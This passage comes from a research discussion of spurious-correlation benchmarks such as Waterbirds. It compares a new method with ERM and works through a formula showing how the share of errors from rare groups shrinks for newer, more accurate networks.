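Two of the five benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. On the skin-lesion benchmark, the new method has the highest AUROC, 0.959, but ERM reaches 0.957. On the version of MNIST with few eights, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 93.9%, slightly above the new method's 93.7%.

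The strongest reason to test newer networks is that a method may need the old network's mistakes in order to work. Garg and colleagues calculate what share of the first network's errors come from the rare groups. If the spurious cue matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the data and the network follows the cue except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases, this is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

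For Waterbirds they use $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, which gives a share of 72%. This assumes the network misclassifies 98% of the rare combinations. If it misclassified 37% of them, in line with ERM's score in their comparison, and still 2% of the common ones, the share would be 49%. With the 17% error rate of the ViT pretrained on Instagram photos, it would be 31%. The hard branch would then contain mostly common combinations that happened to be difficult, and fewer of the rare ones the method relies on.

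Researchers can test a newer model on an existing benchmark whose groups are already known. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) tests a way of removing background features from a large CLIP model on Waterbirds. The method breaks parts of the network into 4,096 components, has GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each one relates to backgrounds or locations, and switches off those rated 3 or higher out of 5. Such a test needs few resources, but it is informative only if the unmodified model still does clearly worse on some groups than on others. Researchers have to measure that gap again for each new model.
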